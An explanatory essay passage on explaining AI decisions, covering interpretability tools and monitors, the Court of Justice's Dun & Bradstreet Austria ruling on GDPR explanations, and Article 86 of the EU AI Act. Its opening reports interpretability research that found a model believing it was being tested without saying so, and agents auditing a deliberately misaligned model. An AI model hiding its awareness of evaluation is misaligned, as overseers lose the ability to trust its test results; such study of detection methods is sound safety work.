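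Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they tested. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents did better than agents with other tools.

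Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. It averages measurements from many positions in a text, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar patterns of activity, largely discards the groups that give poor results and filters out spurious words. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, so the method itself caused some of the original's apparent findings and omissions.

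Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are most useful for suggesting what to check.

A year earlier, in December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind described their own similar move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. The two changes are good evidence that partial accounts can be useful when complete ones are out of reach, but not that specialists would turn down a complete account if they had one.

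### The refused phone contract

Courts have had to decide how much detail to give people who have no access to a system. The leading European case, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The company refused because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy.

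When a fully automated decision significantly affects someone, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK this information. The firm went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. The information it had given her included a score and a statement that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, this information made her credit look very good, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract.

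The firm lost in 2019 but gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that the firm should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given CK on each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

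The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to check whether the firm was telling the truth.

The list is more abstract than it looks. An interval groups values that the formula treats alike, just as "red" groups scarlet with crimson. If the formula gives everyone aged 25 to 34 the same value, only the age interval makes a difference, so the explanation can leave out the exact birthday.

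### Why the formula isn't enough

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" information has to include. The judges began with the wording, which varies between the EU's official languages. In some versions the emphasis is on usefulness or relevance, in others on importance, and the English and German words can mean intelligible or of some value. The Court of Justice treated these meanings as complementary.

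It then considered the purpose of the right. People affected by an automated decision are entitled to express their view of it and contest it, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The GDPR also requires companies to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The judges concluded that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data.

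Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges didn't distinguish between these two failings, but a formula can be short and still mean nothing to the reader, while a description of every step may use familiar words but be too long for the reader to find the step that mattered. The judges also held that a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse not to explain.

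They suggested that it could be enough to explain to the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Suppose an applicant needs 60 points and gets 20 for her age, 20 for her district and 10 for having lived at her address for less than two years. Two years there would have earned her 20. The firm could then tell her, "You scored 50 and needed 60. You would have passed if you had lived at your address for two years." If she has in fact lived there for three years, she knows what to contest.

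This is close to what the interventionists recommend, but like "scarlet rather than cyan", it gives little information about the rest of the pattern. If a neighbouring district is worth 35 points, the applicant would have passed by living there and might have a complaint about discrimination, but she wouldn't learn this from the sentence about her two years.

The judges left it to the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough in CK's case. They ruled out giving only a formula, but it seems firms may still add one to a plain explanation. They also held that the firm must explain how it reached its actual assessment of her and why this differed from the result it had sent her.

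The judgment is based on the wording, context and purpose of the GDPR, and cites no evidence about what people understand. It is therefore good evidence of what companies must explain to people, but not of whether people would understand an explanation that meets the standard. A regulator could test this, though the judgment doesn't require it, by giving refused applicants the explanation and asking them which of several changed applications would pass. Researchers use the same kind of test for language models.

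### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, applies this right to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The list includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. People can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's "main elements" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

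"Main elements" suggests a selective explanation, but the article doesn't specify how to choose them. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the article should matter most when a person made the final decision with help from an AI system.

The consumer organisation BEUC wants the judgment to guide how companies apply Article 86. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should let people recognise a breach of their rights and decide whether to complain. It says the explanation should therefore cover the system's purpose, the data used and how they led to the outcome, and help people find out whether anyone supervised the system properly or checked it for bias. These are reasonable requests, but an explanation that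 met them all would be hard to keep concise. BEUC also says that Article 86 uses the same wording as the GDPR, but the wording differs slightly. The GDPR refers to the "logic involved", while Article 86 refers to the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A court could read Article 86 as requiring less explanation of how the system works.

It is unclear when the right takes effect in practice. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave consumers that date for Article 86. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to the Council of the EU text, this was because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

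The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, and without it there may be no high-risk systems to which the right to an explanation applies. Anyone who asks for an explanation before December 2027 could easily face this objection.

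Older systems may stay outside the right for longer. Another clause of the amending regulation, as copied in *AI Act Documents*, applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin only if their design later changes significantly. The Council of the EU text extends this exemption to units of the same type and model sold afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

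### The applicant, the operator and the auditor

CK needed to know whether the firm had used the right data about her and what would have changed the result. She didn't need to be able to recalculate her score for that. The expert's longer list was instead meant to let her check that the firm's account was true.

The operator, such as an employee of the phone company who reviews refusals, has to decide in each case whether to follow the score. A reviewer with hundreds of cases only needs to learn the scoring rule once. After that, it would be more useful to know what is unusual about each case, for example that the applicant's address history is missing. The explanation operators like best may not be the one that helps them catch the system's mistakes, as Buçinca and colleagues found with the photographs of meals.

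An auditor has to establish whether the system does what the firm says it does, and whether it treats groups of people differently. That takes the formula, the intervals and many other people's scores, which is far too much detail for an applicant. The law gives authorities ways to get such detail. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the case, a country's law can't exclude access every time a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did.

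The 2026 amendment to the AI Act gives similar powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, over the systems it supervises. These include some systems built on general-purpose models, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. According to *AI Act Documents*, the AI Office can copy records, question staff, appoint outside auditors, and order companies to give access to their systems and explain them. A company that gives incorrect or incomplete answers during an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

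The result resembles a layered explanation in which the applicant can't see the lower layers. She gets a short account she can use, but must rely on somebody else to check it against the full one. In CK's case that check mattered more than the level of detail. "We gave these data equal weight" is brief and easy to understand, but it couldn't explain the assessment that had lost her the contract.
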